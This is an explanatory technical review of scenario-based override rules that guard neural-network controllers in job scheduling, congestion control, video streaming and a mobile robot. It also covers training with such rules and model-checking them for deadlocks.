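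Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) avoid the extra runs. Their monitor stores the system's past inputs and answers. For each new input, it searches for earlier inputs within a fixed distance and raises an alarm if one of them got a very different answer. In their example, an image classifier labels a picture "tie" and later labels a very similar one "guitar". The network runs only once per input, and the monitor compares inputs that actually occurred, so nobody has to guess which alterations are realistic. But the monitor can't assess an input that has no close predecessor, and an alarm alone doesn't show which of the two conflicting answers is wrong.

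## Override rules written as scenarios: job scheduling and network congestion

Developers write an override rule when they already know that a certain answer is wrong in a certain situation, so they do not have to estimate whether the answer is doubtful. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepRM, a job scheduler whose network learns from experience when to start a job and when to "pass" and let running jobs free their resources. The network sometimes gave a known wrong answer by picking an empty slot in the queue. The developers added Python code to the module that runs the network to change this choice to "pass".

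The patch deals with that one fault. Katz objects to writing override rules in this form once a system needs many of them.

### Three problems with patches in ordinary code

The first problem is maintenance. Engineers tend to discover a network's faults after deployment and add rules one at a time. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) used formal verification to look for faults and found undesirable behaviour in networks for video streaming, cloud resource management and internet congestion control. DeepRM was one of the affected systems. Each new fault may need another rule, and Katz expects the code to become hard to understand and extend as the rules accumulate.

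Precedence between patches is also unclear. In an invented example, DeepRM has two patches. One changes the choice to "pass" if the network picks an empty slot. The other changes "pass" to slot 3 if the job in slot 3 has waited for 100 steps. The network now picks an empty slot when the job in slot 3 has waited that long. If the patch for empty slots runs first, the choice becomes "pass" and then slot 3, so the job starts. If the patch for slot 3 runs first, there is no "pass" to change yet, so the job keeps waiting. The result depends on the order of the patches, which different people may have written years apart.

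Katz's last concern is that the conditions in a patch can grow more complicated than anyone intended, until they determine part of the scheduler's behaviour in a place where other developers would not think to look.

### Request, wait for and block

Katz proposes writing the rules with scenario-based modelling, which software engineers had already used for web servers and robot controllers. A scenario is a small program that describes one wanted or unwanted behaviour. Scenarios never call each other. Each one runs until it reaches a synchronisation point, where it gives a central program three lists: the events it requests, the events it only waits for, and the events it blocks.

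Once every scenario has reached such a point, the central program triggers one event that at least one scenario requests and no scenario blocks. If scenario k requests the set Rₖ and blocks the set Bₖ, the central program can choose from

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ) minus (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ).

The scenarios that requested or waited for the chosen event then continue to their next synchronisation points, and the others stay where they are. If no event can be chosen, the system is deadlocked and stops.

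Katz illustrates this with a water tank. When the water is low, one scenario requests "add hot" three times and another requests "add cold" three times. Nothing determines the order, so the six events can occur in any of 20 sequences, including ones with three hot events in a row. To keep the temperature steady, an engineer adds a third scenario. It waits for "add hot" while blocking "add cold", then waits for "add cold" while blocking "add hot", and repeats. Hot and cold now alternate in the only possible sequence, without any change to the first two scenarios.

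The order of the rules does not matter in this design, because an event is blocked if any rule blocks it, however many others request it. In the example with two patches, one scenario would block the empty slots and the other would block everything except slot 3, which leaves slot 3 in either order. The drawback is that rules can jointly block every action. Ordinary patches cannot do this, because the last one to run always leaves some choice in place.

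Rules written as scenarios should also be easier to maintain, because engineers can add a new rule as a separate object without editing the old ones. Katz bases this claim on the structure of scenarios and does not report a trial with engineers. For a single rule, the Python patch is probably easier to read, so the benefit would have to come in systems with many rules.

Writing override rules as scenarios only partly solves the problem of hidden logic, though developers would at least know to look for it inside the scenarios. The central program limits how scenarios affect each other, but not what a scenario computes before it reaches a synchronisation point. Katz wrote his scenarios in C++ with the BPC package, and a C++ condition can be as convoluted as a Python one.

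### The network as one more scenario

Katz represents the network as a scenario so that the rules can act on it. This scenario waits for an event that carries an input, then requests every possible output at once. The rules treat the network as a black box that could produce any of these outputs. When the system runs, the central program evaluates the real network and triggers the output with the highest score.

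If a rule blocks that output, the central program takes the one with the next-highest score, and so on down the list. With sₒ as the score of output o and B as the set of everything that the rules block, the system chooses

the output o outside B with the largest sₒ.

The fallback needs no second run of the network, because the first run has already produced all the scores.

Three conventions keep the model faithful to the real system. Only one scenario, called the sensor, requests input events. Other scenarios may wait for an input event but may not block it, since a rule cannot change what the sensors measure. Only the network's scenario may request outputs, so a rule can never request an action directly, but it can force one by blocking all the others.

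The rules don't depend on how the network computes its scores, so developers can retrain the network without rewriting the rules, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their meaning. An output that a rule blocks stays blocked whatever the scores are. For the behaviours a rule covers, this is a stronger guarantee than any sampling guard gives, but it depends on the rule receiving correct inputs.

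### Continuous values

Defining a separate event for every possible input works only when there are few possible inputs. Five slots that are each full or empty have 32 combinations, but two real numbers have infinitely many. Katz therefore uses an extension in which events are variables with a type. One scenario might request an integer of at least 5 while another blocks every integer of 7 or more. The central program passes both conditions to a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy them and returns 5 or 6.

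With this extension, a single event can carry all the inputs of a network, and a rule can read the individual numbers. The toy network's override rule, for example, becomes a scenario that waits for the event carrying x₁ and x₂. If x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, the scenario blocks A, so the network has to take B. Otherwise, the scenario goes back to waiting.

If a network scores a list of actions, as it does in all of Katz's case studies, an override can select the action with the next-highest score. Overrides are harder to define when the network outputs a number directly, such as a steering angle, because there are no other scored options. If a rule blocks angles above 7 degrees and the network outputs 8, a solver given only the rule could return 6 degrees or −30. An engineer would also have to specify a preference, such as the permitted angle closest to the network's output.

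### The DeepRM rule line by line

Katz wrote a scenario for the fault that the DeepRM developers had patched. The queue has five slots. The outputs y₁ to y₅ select the job in the slot with that number, and y₀ is "pass". The input event x includes five values, x[1] to x[5], each true if its slot holds a job. In plain pseudocode, the scenario is:

```
1  repeat forever:
2      wait for the input event x
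3      blocked = empty list
4      for i from 1 to 5:
5          if x[i] is false, add y_i to blocked
6      wait for any output event, while blocking those in blocked
```

The scenario waits at line 2 until the scheduler must make a decision. Line 3 clears the list from the previous decision. Lines 4 and 5 go through the queue and list the output for each empty slot. At line 6, the scenario passes the list to the central program, which picks the network's best remaining output. That output resumes the scenario, which returns to line 2.

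If jobs are waiting only in slots 1 and 4, the list contains y₂, y₃ and y₅, and the network chooses among the two jobs and "pass". If the queue is empty, only "pass" remains. The scenario never blocks y₀, so on its own it cannot cause a deadlock.

The rule checks only whether a job exists. It would allow a job that needs more memory than the cluster has free, so an engineer would need a second scenario to prevent that choice.

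### Blocking an action or replacing it

This scenario can behave differently from the original patch. Suppose the network scores an empty slot 0.5, a real job 0.3 and "pass" 0.2. The network picks the empty slot, so the patch replaces that choice with "pass" and nothing starts. The scenario blocks the empty slot, which leaves the real job with the highest score, so the job starts. Katz does not discuss this difference.

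Passing may be better than starting the waiting job, even though the network ranked the job above "pass", because DeepRM sometimes has good reason to leave resources idle. According to a poster by Mao and colleagues, its gains come from holding back big jobs to leave room for small ones. If the waiting job is big, starting it could block small jobs that arrive a moment later.

The score of 0.5 for an empty slot may also have a sensible explanation. If the system already treated an empty slot as "pass" during training, the two choices had the same effect, and training did not favor either one. The combined score for doing nothing is then 0.7, against 0.3 for the job. The patch follows the larger score, whereas the scenario discards the 0.5 and starts the job. If empty slots had some other effect during training, the 0.5 is an error, and "pass" may waste a step. Even then, the network's second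 choice is not very trustworthy, because the network ranked a nonexistent job first.

One could answer this question for DeepRM by running both versions on the same stream of jobs and comparing how long the jobs take, but Katz did not run this experiment.

The original patch can also be written as a scenario, but the six lines above would not work because they determine what to block before the network's choice is known. With typed events, the scenario could read the scores first and block everything except "pass" if an empty slot had the highest score. The system would have to announce the scores before committing to an action.

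Blocking is suitable when an engineer knows that an action is wrong but not which action is right. The network then selects from the remaining actions, so the quality of the result depends on how well it ranks its lower choices, which developers seldom test. If the engineer knows the right action, the rule can replace the wrong one with it, which makes the result predictable. For example, if the replacement is "pass", the scheduler will pass after every such fault.

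### The Custard rule: safety and liveness

The DeepRM rule enforces a safety property, which states that nothing bad ever happens. A single assignment to an empty slot violates it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as every waiting job getting its turn. No finite record can show that a liveness property has failed, because the good thing might still happen at the next step.

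Katz's example of a liveness problem is Custard, a system that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network link. Custard's neural network receives measurements of the link, such as the share of data lost, the throughput and the delay, and selects the next sending rate. A rate that is too high congests the link, while one that is too low leaves capacity unused. Custard can detect spare capacity only by trying a higher rate.

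A neural network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. So if the link is steady and the measurements repeat, Custard repeats its rate, which keeps the link steady. It can stay at a rate that is too low until something outside the system changes. No single decision is clearly wrong, so a rule that checks one decision at a time can't catch the problem.

When the inputs and the selected rate have stayed the same for ten rounds, Katz's scenario blocks that rate, and the neural network has to select a different one. The scenario itself keeps the record of recent rounds, so the neural network needs no changes.

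The rule guarantees that the rate changes, but not that it increases. Suppose the current rate scores 0.6, the next lower rate 0.3 and the next higher rate 0.1. When the rule blocks the current rate, Custard switches to the lower one and gets no information about the spare capacity. This is quite likely for a controller that tends to choose rates that are too low, since its second choice may be too low as well. A rule that blocked the current rate and all lower ones would force an increase. That rule would need an exception for the highest rate, where it would otherwise block every output.

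Another weakness is that Katz's rule treats a link as steady only when the inputs repeat exactly, which he describes as a simplification. Measured delays usually vary a little between rounds, so the rule might hardly ever apply on a real link. An engineer could round the measurements or allow a tolerance, but would then have to choose how much variation still counts as steady. Katz adds that in practice the rule should perhaps apply only when conditions are good as well as steady. Otherwise, it also forces a change when Custard has correctly settled on a low rate for a poor link.

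If Custard's rate was right all along and Custard returns to it after every forced change, the rule makes an unnecessary change in at most one round in eleven. This may be acceptable for data transfer, because a bad rate lasts only one round. The same rule would be dangerous in a car, where it could block the brakes after ten identical rounds of braking.

Katz also suggests blocking an action at random with a very low probability. If the probability is p in each round, the chance that the rule has not acted after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, this is 37 percent after 100 rounds and about 1 percent after 460. The rule eventually acts with probability 1, but it has no fixed deadline. The counter, in contrast, enforces a deadline of eleven rounds. Strictly speaking, "no more than ten identical rounds in a row" is a safety property, because an eleventh identical round would violate it.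 The deadline is probably an advantage for engineers, because they can test whether a rule meets it but can't test whether a rule will eventually act.

The long-term effect of a forced rate change depends on whether the neural network is still learning. Katz has in mind systems that continue to learn during operation. If the new rate works well, such a system will select it more often, and the rule will act less often. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn from the change, but the measurements from the new rate become part of its next inputs and may lead it to choose differently. If they don't, it returns to its old rate until the rule acts again.

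### Video streaming and recurrent networks

The extended paper, *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules* (Katz, 2021), adds a case study on Pensieve, a system that chooses the picture quality for each chunk of a video while the viewer watches. Its network takes as input earlier choices and download speeds, the number of chunks left, and the buffer (video downloaded but not yet played), and selects one of six quality levels. High quality looks better, but the video stops if the buffer runs empty.

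Verification had revealed dozens of cases in which Pensieve selected an odd quality for the last chunk. If the buffer is quite full and all recent chunks were in the highest quality, the last one should be too. If the buffer is nearly empty and all recent chunks were in the lowest quality, the last one should also be in the lowest. Pensieve sometimes selected a different quality in both situations.

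The rule applies to a set number of final chunks. If all of them except the last have arrived at the same quality, it blocks every other quality level for the last chunk. This leaves only one possible output, so the rule replaces the network's choice even though it can only block outputs.

As Katz first describes it, the rule does not check the buffer, though he says engineers could add that condition. The desired behaviour includes it, because without it the rule can override Pensieve when Pensieve's choice is correct. If the connection fails just before the last chunk, after a run of chunks in the highest quality, Pensieve might correctly switch to a lower quality, but the rule would force the highest one and the video could stop.

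The paper also extends override rules to recurrent networks, which store some values between inputs and are common in translation and speech recognition. An override rule for such a network has four parts, ⟨P, M, Q, α⟩, where the new part, M, is a condition on the stored values.

Katz gives a small example with two inputs, two outputs and one stored value m that starts at 0. For the input (1, 0), the outputs are 1 and 2, so the network selects the second action and stores m = 1. If the same input arrives again, the stored value raises the outputs to 2 and 4, and the network would select the second action again. Consider the rule

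⟨x₁ > 0, m > 0, true, first action⟩.

It does not apply in the first round, because m is still 0. It applies in the second round, and the system takes the first action. A rule based only on the current input could not treat the two rounds differently.

In this example, m has a clear meaning because it is the sum of the positive values of x₁ received so far. A trained recurrent network may store hundreds of values whose meaning nobody knows, which makes a sensible condition M as hard to write as a rule about individual pixels. It is often better for the scenario to keep its own record of past inputs, as the Custard scenario does, because a sum or count defined by the engineer has a known meaning and keeps it when developers retrain the network. Katz tried the extension only on the small example, not on a trained recurrent network.

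### What the case studies measured

Katz's case studies show that engineers can write rules for real systems as short scenarios, but they include no measurements of the rules in operation. For DeepRM, Katz does not report how often the network picked an empty slot or how the scenario changed the number of jobs completed. For Custard, he gives no figures for how often the rule would apply, how much spare capacity it would find, or how much the forced changes would reduce throughput. *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (2023) is a later case study that attempts to apply the approach in practice and includes its own trials.

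The DeepRM rule guarantees that the scheduler will never select an empty slot, as long as the slot information is correct, because the scenario blocks that output every time. It is unclear whether this improves or worsens the scheduler's performance. The Custard rule may not even have its intended effect, since it may lower the rate when the aim was to raise it.

### Whether enough rules would make the network redundant

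Katz thinks that override rules will not eventually contain everything the network has learned, even if engineers keep adding them. He argues that the rules typically forbid some options and still rely on the network to rank the rest. He expects engineers to maintain and extend the network and its rules together.

The DeepRM rule supports his view. With k empty slots, it leaves the network 6 − k actions. When the queue is full, which is also when scheduling is hardest, the rule blocks nothing and the network makes the whole decision. Even many more rules of this kind would not determine which of five waiting jobs should go first.

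His argument is weaker for rules that allow only one action. The Pensieve rule fully determines the decision, though only for one chunk of each video. Enough such rules, covering enough situations, would amount to a hand-written controller.

A hand-written controller was a realistic alternative to DeepRM from the start. In their abstract, Mao and colleagues say DeepRM performs comparably to state-of-the-art heuristics, which are hand-written scheduling methods. Their poster reports that it did better than existing schemes when the workload was many small jobs with an occasional big one. A company with that workload has a reason to keep the network and guard it, but one whose jobs are all alike might get similar results from a heuristic that only considers jobs that exist, and would then not need the rule.

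Engineers can measure how much a network still contributes by recording how often the rules block its first choice. A rate of 1 percent means the network still determines nearly all of the system's decisions. If the rules block half of its choices, the engineers should probably retrain the network or try the system without it.

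## Override rules tested on a congestion controller and a mobile robot

Katz's case studies showed how to write override rules but not how well a guarded system performs. In *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, Ashrov and Katz connected scenarios to two existing systems and ran both in simulators. One is Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data over a network. The other steers the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. Some of the rules they wanted for each system depended on the neural network's choice, which made them awkward to write as scenarios.

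### Making Aurora give way to other traffic

Aurora divides time into consecutive monitor intervals. At the start of each interval, its neural network picks a sending rate from a continuous range, and Aurora keeps that rate until the interval ends. Aurora then computes statistics on the transfer, which the network uses as input for its next choice. The objective is high throughput, which gives Aurora no incentive to leave capacity for other traffic.

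Ashrov and Katz first placed the network inside a scenario model and found that it performed about as well as the original. They then tried to add scavenger mode, a behaviour that Aurora was never trained for. In this mode, the controller gives up its share of the link when other traffic needs it and speeds up again when that traffic subsides.

Three scenarios implement this mode. The first inspects the state of the physical network and signals when Aurora should yield and when it may recover. After a "yield" signal, the second scenario replaces the neural network's rate with a lower one. The rate can drop at once to a fixed low value, fall in steps, or decay exponentially. After a "restore" signal, the third scenario either returns to the neural network's rate immediately or raises the rate gradually, a policy called slow start.

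The gradual reductions didn't fit Katz's original scheme, in which a rule can only block outputs. Suppose the neural network is about to choose a rate of 8 and the rule should halve it. The scenario would have to block every rate except 4, but it hands in its list of blocked events before the central program evaluates the neural network. It learns of the 8 only when the central program has triggered it, and by then the decision is over. (A drop to a fixed rate doesn't have this problem, because the scenario can block all other rates without knowing the neural network's choice.)

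Ashrov and Katz worked around this with an extra event they call a proxy. The neural network's choice of 8 still triggers an event, but that event no longer sets the rate. The reducing scenario waits for it, halves the number and requests a second event that carries the 4. The restoring scenario needed a third event of the same kind. While active, the restoring scenario also blocks the reduced rate, so recovery takes priority over yielding.

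### The simulator runs

In one run, Ashrov and Katz compared the rate the neural network chose with the rate the guarded system used. The two were the same until the first scenario signalled a yield. The guarded system's rate then fell to the fixed low value, rose again under slow start, and kept alternating between the two modes.

In another run, guarded Aurora shared a simulated link with PCC-IXP, a simple protocol that adjusts its rate with a hard-coded function. Aurora's throughput fell and rose with its sending rate, and PCC-IXP's throughput increased when Aurora yielded. Ashrov and Katz chart the results in megabytes per second but don't state in the text how much either protocol gained or lost. They only speculate that Aurora's yielding caused the increase. A run of PCC-IXP next to the unmodified Aurora would have been a useful comparison.

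They take the alternation as a sign that the first scenario responds to changing conditions, but the scenario might also be responding to Aurora's behaviour. If Aurora slows down, the link becomes less crowded, which could look as if the competing traffic had subsided. Aurora then speeds up and crowds the link again. A good scavenger would stay slow for as long as the other sender is busy. PCC-IXP is designed to maximise its throughput and ran in parallel with Aurora, so Aurora's returns to a high rate may be mistakes.

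These runs show that scenarios can change a neural network's continuous output without retraining. They are weak evidence that scavenger mode works, because Ashrov and Katz chose the competitor and the conditions, and a simulated link with one other sender is much simpler than the internet.

### Two rules for a robot without a map

The robot controller comes from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022). The robot has to reach a target without a map and without hitting anything. At each step, its network receives distance readings from a laser sensor (lidar), along with the angle and distance to the target. The network returns probabilities for moving forward, turning left and turning right, and the controller draws one action at random with those probabilities.

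Ashrov and Katz therefore had to change what happens when a rule blocks the chosen action. The central program now draws again until it gets an action that no rule blocks, instead of taking the action with the next-highest score. If the probabilities are 0.2 for forward, 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, and a rule blocks forward, the robot turns left with a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent, and right with a probability of 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent.

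Their first rule prevents collisions with an obstacle directly ahead. If a forward-facing distance reading is below 0.22, the rule blocks "forward". It needs only the network's inputs, so an ordinary scenario can enforce it. The guarantee holds only if the sensor detects the obstacle and measures its distance correctly. The network Corsi and colleagues describe gets only seven lidar readings, so it could miss something as thin as a table leg standing between two of them.

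Ashrov and Katz based the second rule, ConservativeAction, on the robot's behavior. They noticed that weaker agents (an agent is one trained network with its controller), such as those that reached the target about half the time, repeatedly took actions to which the network had given a low probability, and that this often ended in a collision. The rule accepts an action only if its probability meets a threshold. Like the halved sending rate, this depends on the choice made in the current step, so it also needed a proxy event. If the drawn action's probability is below the threshold, the scenario sends the same input through the network again and repeats this until the draw produces an acceptable action.

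With fixed weights, the same input gives the same probabilities, so drawing repeatedly has the same effect as removing the unlikely actions. In the example above, a threshold of 0.25 would remove "forward", with the same result as blocking it. The threshold can't be too high, because with three actions the highest probability may be only slightly above one third. If the threshold is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no draw is acceptable, and the robot would wait indefinitely unless the program limits the number of attempts.

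### A hundred starts per agent

To test ConservativeAction, Ashrov and Katz trained agents whose success rates ranged from 4 to 96 percent. Each agent attempted a maze from 100 random starting points, first without the rule and then with it. They counted how often the agent reached the target and how often it collided, and averaged the number of steps in the successful attempts.

They report that the rule significantly reduced collisions, with smaller gains for agents that were already good. They suggest that strong agents are more confident in their choices, so the rule intervenes less. The success rate also generally rose. They single out the "mediocre" agents, with success rates between 16 and 70 percent, as able to find the target but in need of help with obstacles. Successful attempts also took fewer steps on average. As with Aurora, the sizes of these effects appear only in charts.

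If an agent succeeds half the time, its measured success rate varies by chance between sets of 100 attempts. The difference between two such sets has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a gain of less than about 14 points for a single agent could be luck. The trend across many agents is better evidence than any one pair of results.

A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the rule makes the robot's actions less random. With a threshold above 0.5, at most one action can pass, and it is always the one with the highest probability. Ashrov and Katz could have tested this explanation by having each agent always take its most likely action, which needs no scenario. If that worked equally well, the experiment would be weak evidence for override rules and stronger evidence that drawing actions at random has drawbacks. The smaller gains for strong agents also fit this explanation,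 since a network that gives one action a very high probability already acts with little randomness.

The trials also leave out some possible drawbacks of the rules. An attempt can end in success, a collision, a timeout or an unknown failure, and Ashrov and Katz discuss only the first two. A cautious rule might turn some collisions into timeouts. In a hypothetical 100 attempts, if collisions fell from 40 to 20 and successes rose from 50 to 60, ten more would end in a timeout or an unknown failure. That may still be an improvement, because a stopped robot is easier to deal with than one that has hit somebody. The extra network runs also take time, which a count of steps doesn't include.

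Training and testing both took place in simulation, in a single fixed maze where only the starting point changed. Ashrov and Katz wrote ConservativeAction after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent, and agents trained by the same method in the same environment were likely to show the same fault. A new maze or a physical robot would have been a harder test. They didn't measure the effect of the obstacle rule, although it is the better example of a rule based on an engineer's knowledge of the world.

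### Modifier scenarios

Ashrov and Katz were dissatisfied with proxy events because each one requires engineers to rename events in existing scenarios, although the main attraction of scenarios is that engineers can add new rules without changing old ones. The system also can't run without the proxy's scenario, which has to pass on every decision, even those it doesn't change. It is also unclear how to arrange several proxies.

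They therefore propose a new type, the modifier scenario, which sees the requested and blocked events before the central program triggers one of them. Let E be the set of all events. A modifier scenario is a tuple

⟨S, s₀, δ, f⟩,

where S is its set of states (its synchronisation points), s₀ is the state in which it starts, and δ gives its next state after each event. An ordinary scenario has the same three parts, along with two lists for each state, one of requested events and one of blocked events. The modifier has a function in place of those lists:

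f : S × 2^E × 2^E → E.

The symbol 2^E stands for all possible sets of events. The function f takes the modifier's current state s, the set R of everything the other scenarios request and the set B of everything they block, and returns one event. If R minus B is empty, the system is deadlocked as before. Otherwise, the central program triggers

e = f(s, R, B).

Suppose the obstacle rule is an ordinary scenario and ConservativeAction is a modifier with a threshold of 0.25. The lidar reads 0.18 straight ahead, and the network gives "forward" a probability of 0.50, "left" 0.35 and "right" 0.15. The decision then goes as follows:

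1. The sensor's scenario triggers an event with the readings. Because 0.18 is below 0.22, the obstacle rule moves to a state in which it blocks "forward".
2. The network's scenario requests all three actions and attaches their probabilities. R now contains all three, and B contains "forward".
3. The central program checks that R minus B is not empty. It still contains "left" and "right".
4. The modifier's function f discards "forward" because B contains it, and "right" because 0.15 is below the threshold. It returns "left".
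5. The central program triggers "left", the robot turns, and the scenarios that were waiting for an action continue.

With the obstacle rule alone, the robot would have turned right 30 percent of the time. The modifier prevents this within the same step, without renaming events.

For Aurora, R would contain the rate 8 and f would return 4, even though no scenario had requested 4. A modifier could also reproduce the original DeepRM patch by returning "pass" whenever the highest-scoring request is an empty slot.

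This flexibility weakens the guarantee in Katz's rules that an output blocked by a scenario stays blocked, because f can return any event in E, including one from B. If one rule forbids sending rates below 5 and a modifier halves 8 to 4 without checking B, the modifier breaks the rule. Engineers can avoid this by writing f so that it never returns a blocked event, but they then have to check f as carefully as the rules it could overrule. The definition also provides for one modifier per model, so two rules that both adjust the sending rate would have to share a function, and someone would have to decide which adjustment comes first.

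### Using the same rules in training

Developers can also use a scenario while they train the network, so that the network learns to avoid what the scenario blocks. Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on Aurora. They wanted to stop it from taking more and more of a shared link, so they wrote a scenario against three increases of the sending rate in a row. (As printed, their code starts blocking after the third increase, although the text says it blocks the third one. A rule needs testing like any other program.)

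In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over time. Yerushalmi and colleagues run the scenario alongside and leave the network free to take a blocked action, but they change the reward to

α · r − Δ if the scenario blocks the action, and r otherwise,

where r is the original reward. They set α to 0, so a blocked action lost its normal reward, and used a penalty of 4.5. (They give Δ as −4.5, which would make the formula pay a bonus, so the sign is probably a slip.) The size of the penalty took some searching. Penalties below 2 were too small for the network to learn the rule, and penalties of 10 or more kept it from learning its main task.

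The ordinary agent broke the rule 35 to 45 times per 400-step training episode, a rate of 9 to 11 percent. The agent trained with the scenario broke it once or twice per episode, a rate of about 0.34 percent. Both reached a similar reward, but the scenario-trained agent needed about 40,000 epochs and the ordinary one about 3,000. Yerushalmi and colleagues compared only one agent of each kind, so part of the gap in training time could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the roughly 30-fold drop in violations.

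They did not measure whether other senders got a fairer share of the link, which was the purpose of the rule. The scenario also takes only Aurora's actions as input, not the state of the link, so it penalises a third increase even when nobody else is using the capacity. In a later journal article, *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling*, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues extend the method to several constraints at once.

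### Three habits of the Turtlebot

Corsi and colleagues used scenarios in training to remove three unwanted behaviors from Turtlebot agents. The agents turned back and forth on the spot, turned more than 180 degrees when turning the other way would have been shorter, and turned away from targets that were straight ahead and unobstructed. These behaviors waste time and energy, and they appeared even in agents that reached the target about 95 percent of the time.

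Their method replaces the hand-picked penalty with one that adjusts itself. Let J be the expected total reward in an episode, Cₖ the expected number of violations of rule k, and dₖ the number that the developers will tolerate. Training tries to maximise

J − Σ λₖ (Cₖ − dₖ).

Each λₖ is a weight that grows while the agent breaks rule k more than dₖ times per episode and shrinks when it breaks the rule less often. Because the weights adjust automatically, developers don't have to retune a penalty whenever they add a rule. The standard version of the method reduced violations but failed to reach a high success rate, because the weights grew so fast that the agent neglected its target. Corsi and colleagues therefore capped the combined weight of the rules at half of the total. They also left the rules out of the objective until the agent had succeeded in more than 60 percent of its last 100 episodes.

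They trained more than 100 agents with each algorithm. With ordinary training, the agents averaged about 13 violations of the first rule per episode, 3 of the second and 17 of the third. When training included the rules, all three kinds of violation almost disappeared, and the average success rate rose from about 87 to about 95 percent. The figure of 13 may overstate how often the robot reversed direction. In the printed code, once the robot has turned left and then right, both turns stay blocked until it moves forward, so every further turn counts as another violation.

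Corsi and colleagues also ran their agents on a physical Turtlebot and say that it behaved much as it did in simulation, though they give no figures for those runs. They used the complete verifier Marabou to search all possible inputs for violations. They checked 60 agents from each kind of training, all with a success rate above 85 percent, and allowed 36 hours per query.

| Rule | Ordinary training: can violate / proven never to / undecided | Training with rules: can violate / proven never to / undecided |
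|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turns | 60 / 0 / 0 | 22 / 38 / 0 |
| No turns over 180 degrees | 51 / 0 / 9 | 0 / 41 / 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 34 / 17 |

These proofs are the strongest evidence in these studies, because they don't depend on which mazes the researchers picked. No ordinary agent was proven to obey any rule, while each rule was proven for more than half of the rule-trained agents. But 22 of the 60 rule-trained agents can still turn back and forth for some input, although they hardly ever did so in the simulator. Those inputs may be readings that no real room would produce, so the 22 agents are not necessarily unsafe in use. At most 34 agents can have proofs for all three rules, and the table doesn't show how many do.

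### Rare violations and forbidden ones

Training with rules changes how likely the network is to choose a forbidden action. Controllers that draw actions at random usually compute the probability of action i from its score sᵢ as

exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

which is never exactly zero. Training can push the score of a forbidden action far down, but a small probability remains. The objective also concerns an average over episodes, so a rare violation costs the agent very little, and training can correct only what happens in situations the agent encounters. A new building may produce readings that never came up.

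Yerushalmi and colleagues' Aurora agent breaks its rule in 0.34 percent of decisions, or about once in 300. If these violations were independent, about three quarters of all 400-step episodes would contain at least one. Using the same scenario as a runtime guard would prevent all of them.

Whether it is worth eliminating every violation depends on the rule. An occasional unnecessary turn wastes a second or two, and training removes nearly all of them without adding anything at runtime. A rate of one in 300 is clearly too high for driving into a wall. Retraining also isn't always possible, since a company that buys a controller may have neither the training environment nor the right to change the weights. A runtime rule is ready as soon as someone has written and tested it, while the Aurora agent needed about 13 times as much training.

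The two uses work well together. A runtime rule would override roughly one in ten decisions by the ordinary Aurora agent, each time imposing a rate the agent had not chosen and possibly putting it in a situation it had never learned to handle. After training with the rule, the agent would be overridden in about one in 300 decisions. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) uses a simple linear controller as the backup, which is usually worse than the neural network at keeping a system stable. Too many interventions can therefore make the system less stable, so an optimisation procedure sets the intervention threshold to avoid unnecessary ones.

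Another way to combine them is to enforce the rules during training as well. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yaacov, Weiss, Ashrov, Katz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that mixes pancake batter. One scenario blocks any addition that would make the batter too thick or too thin for the mixer. Others block the blueberries until three quarters of the batter is in and it is thin enough not to crush them. These rules allow many orders of adding the ingredients, but in some of them the batter is never thin enough at the right time, so the pancakes get no blueberries. A reward for adding the blueberries lets the program learn an order that works. Blocking enforces the safety properties, while the reward encourages the liveness property that the blueberries eventually go in.

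With a penalty in training, the robot can always choose an action, even if every action lowers its reward, but a set of runtime rules may block every action at once. This could happen if the Turtlebot used the obstacle rule and the first two of Corsi and colleagues' rules as runtime guards. The robot might meet an obstacle and turn left through half a circle, only to face a person who had stepped in behind it. The obstacle rule would then block "forward", the rule against long turns would block "left", and the rule against turning back and forth would block "right".

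## Checking that the rules always leave a safe action

Katz shows that two rules are enough to cause a deadlock, using a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. One rule forces y₂ by blocking y₁ whenever x₁ is positive and x₂ is below x₁. A second engineer, worried that the network might always pick y₂, adds a rule that blocks y₂ once after three y₂ outputs in a row. If the system then receives the input (2, 1) repeatedly, the first rule blocks y₁ every time. After three y₂ outputs, the second rule blocks y₂ as well, so no output is allowed.

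| Round | y₁ | y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blocked | free | y₂ |
| 2 | blocked | free | y₂ |
| 3 | blocked | free | y₂ |
| 4 | blocked | blocked | none |

The system stops in round 4. (Katz writes that three rounds with this input are enough, but the second rule acts only after the third y₂.) Either rule alone would have left an output in every round, so each engineer could have tested their own rule thoroughly without finding the fault.

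### How a model checker finds the deadlock

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and reports any state with a specified fault. Here the fault is that the rules block every output the network could choose. There are infinitely many possible inputs, but all that matters about each one is whether it meets the first rule's condition. The second rule also depends on a count of recent y₂ outputs, from 0 to 3. This gives eight combinations. Seven of them leave at least one output available, but when the count is 3 and the condition holds, the rules block every output.

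The checker reports the fault with a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to it from the start. Here the sequence is (2, 1) followed by y₂ three times, and then (2, 1) once more. From it, the rules' author can see which events brought the rules into conflict and which rules block the outputs at the end.

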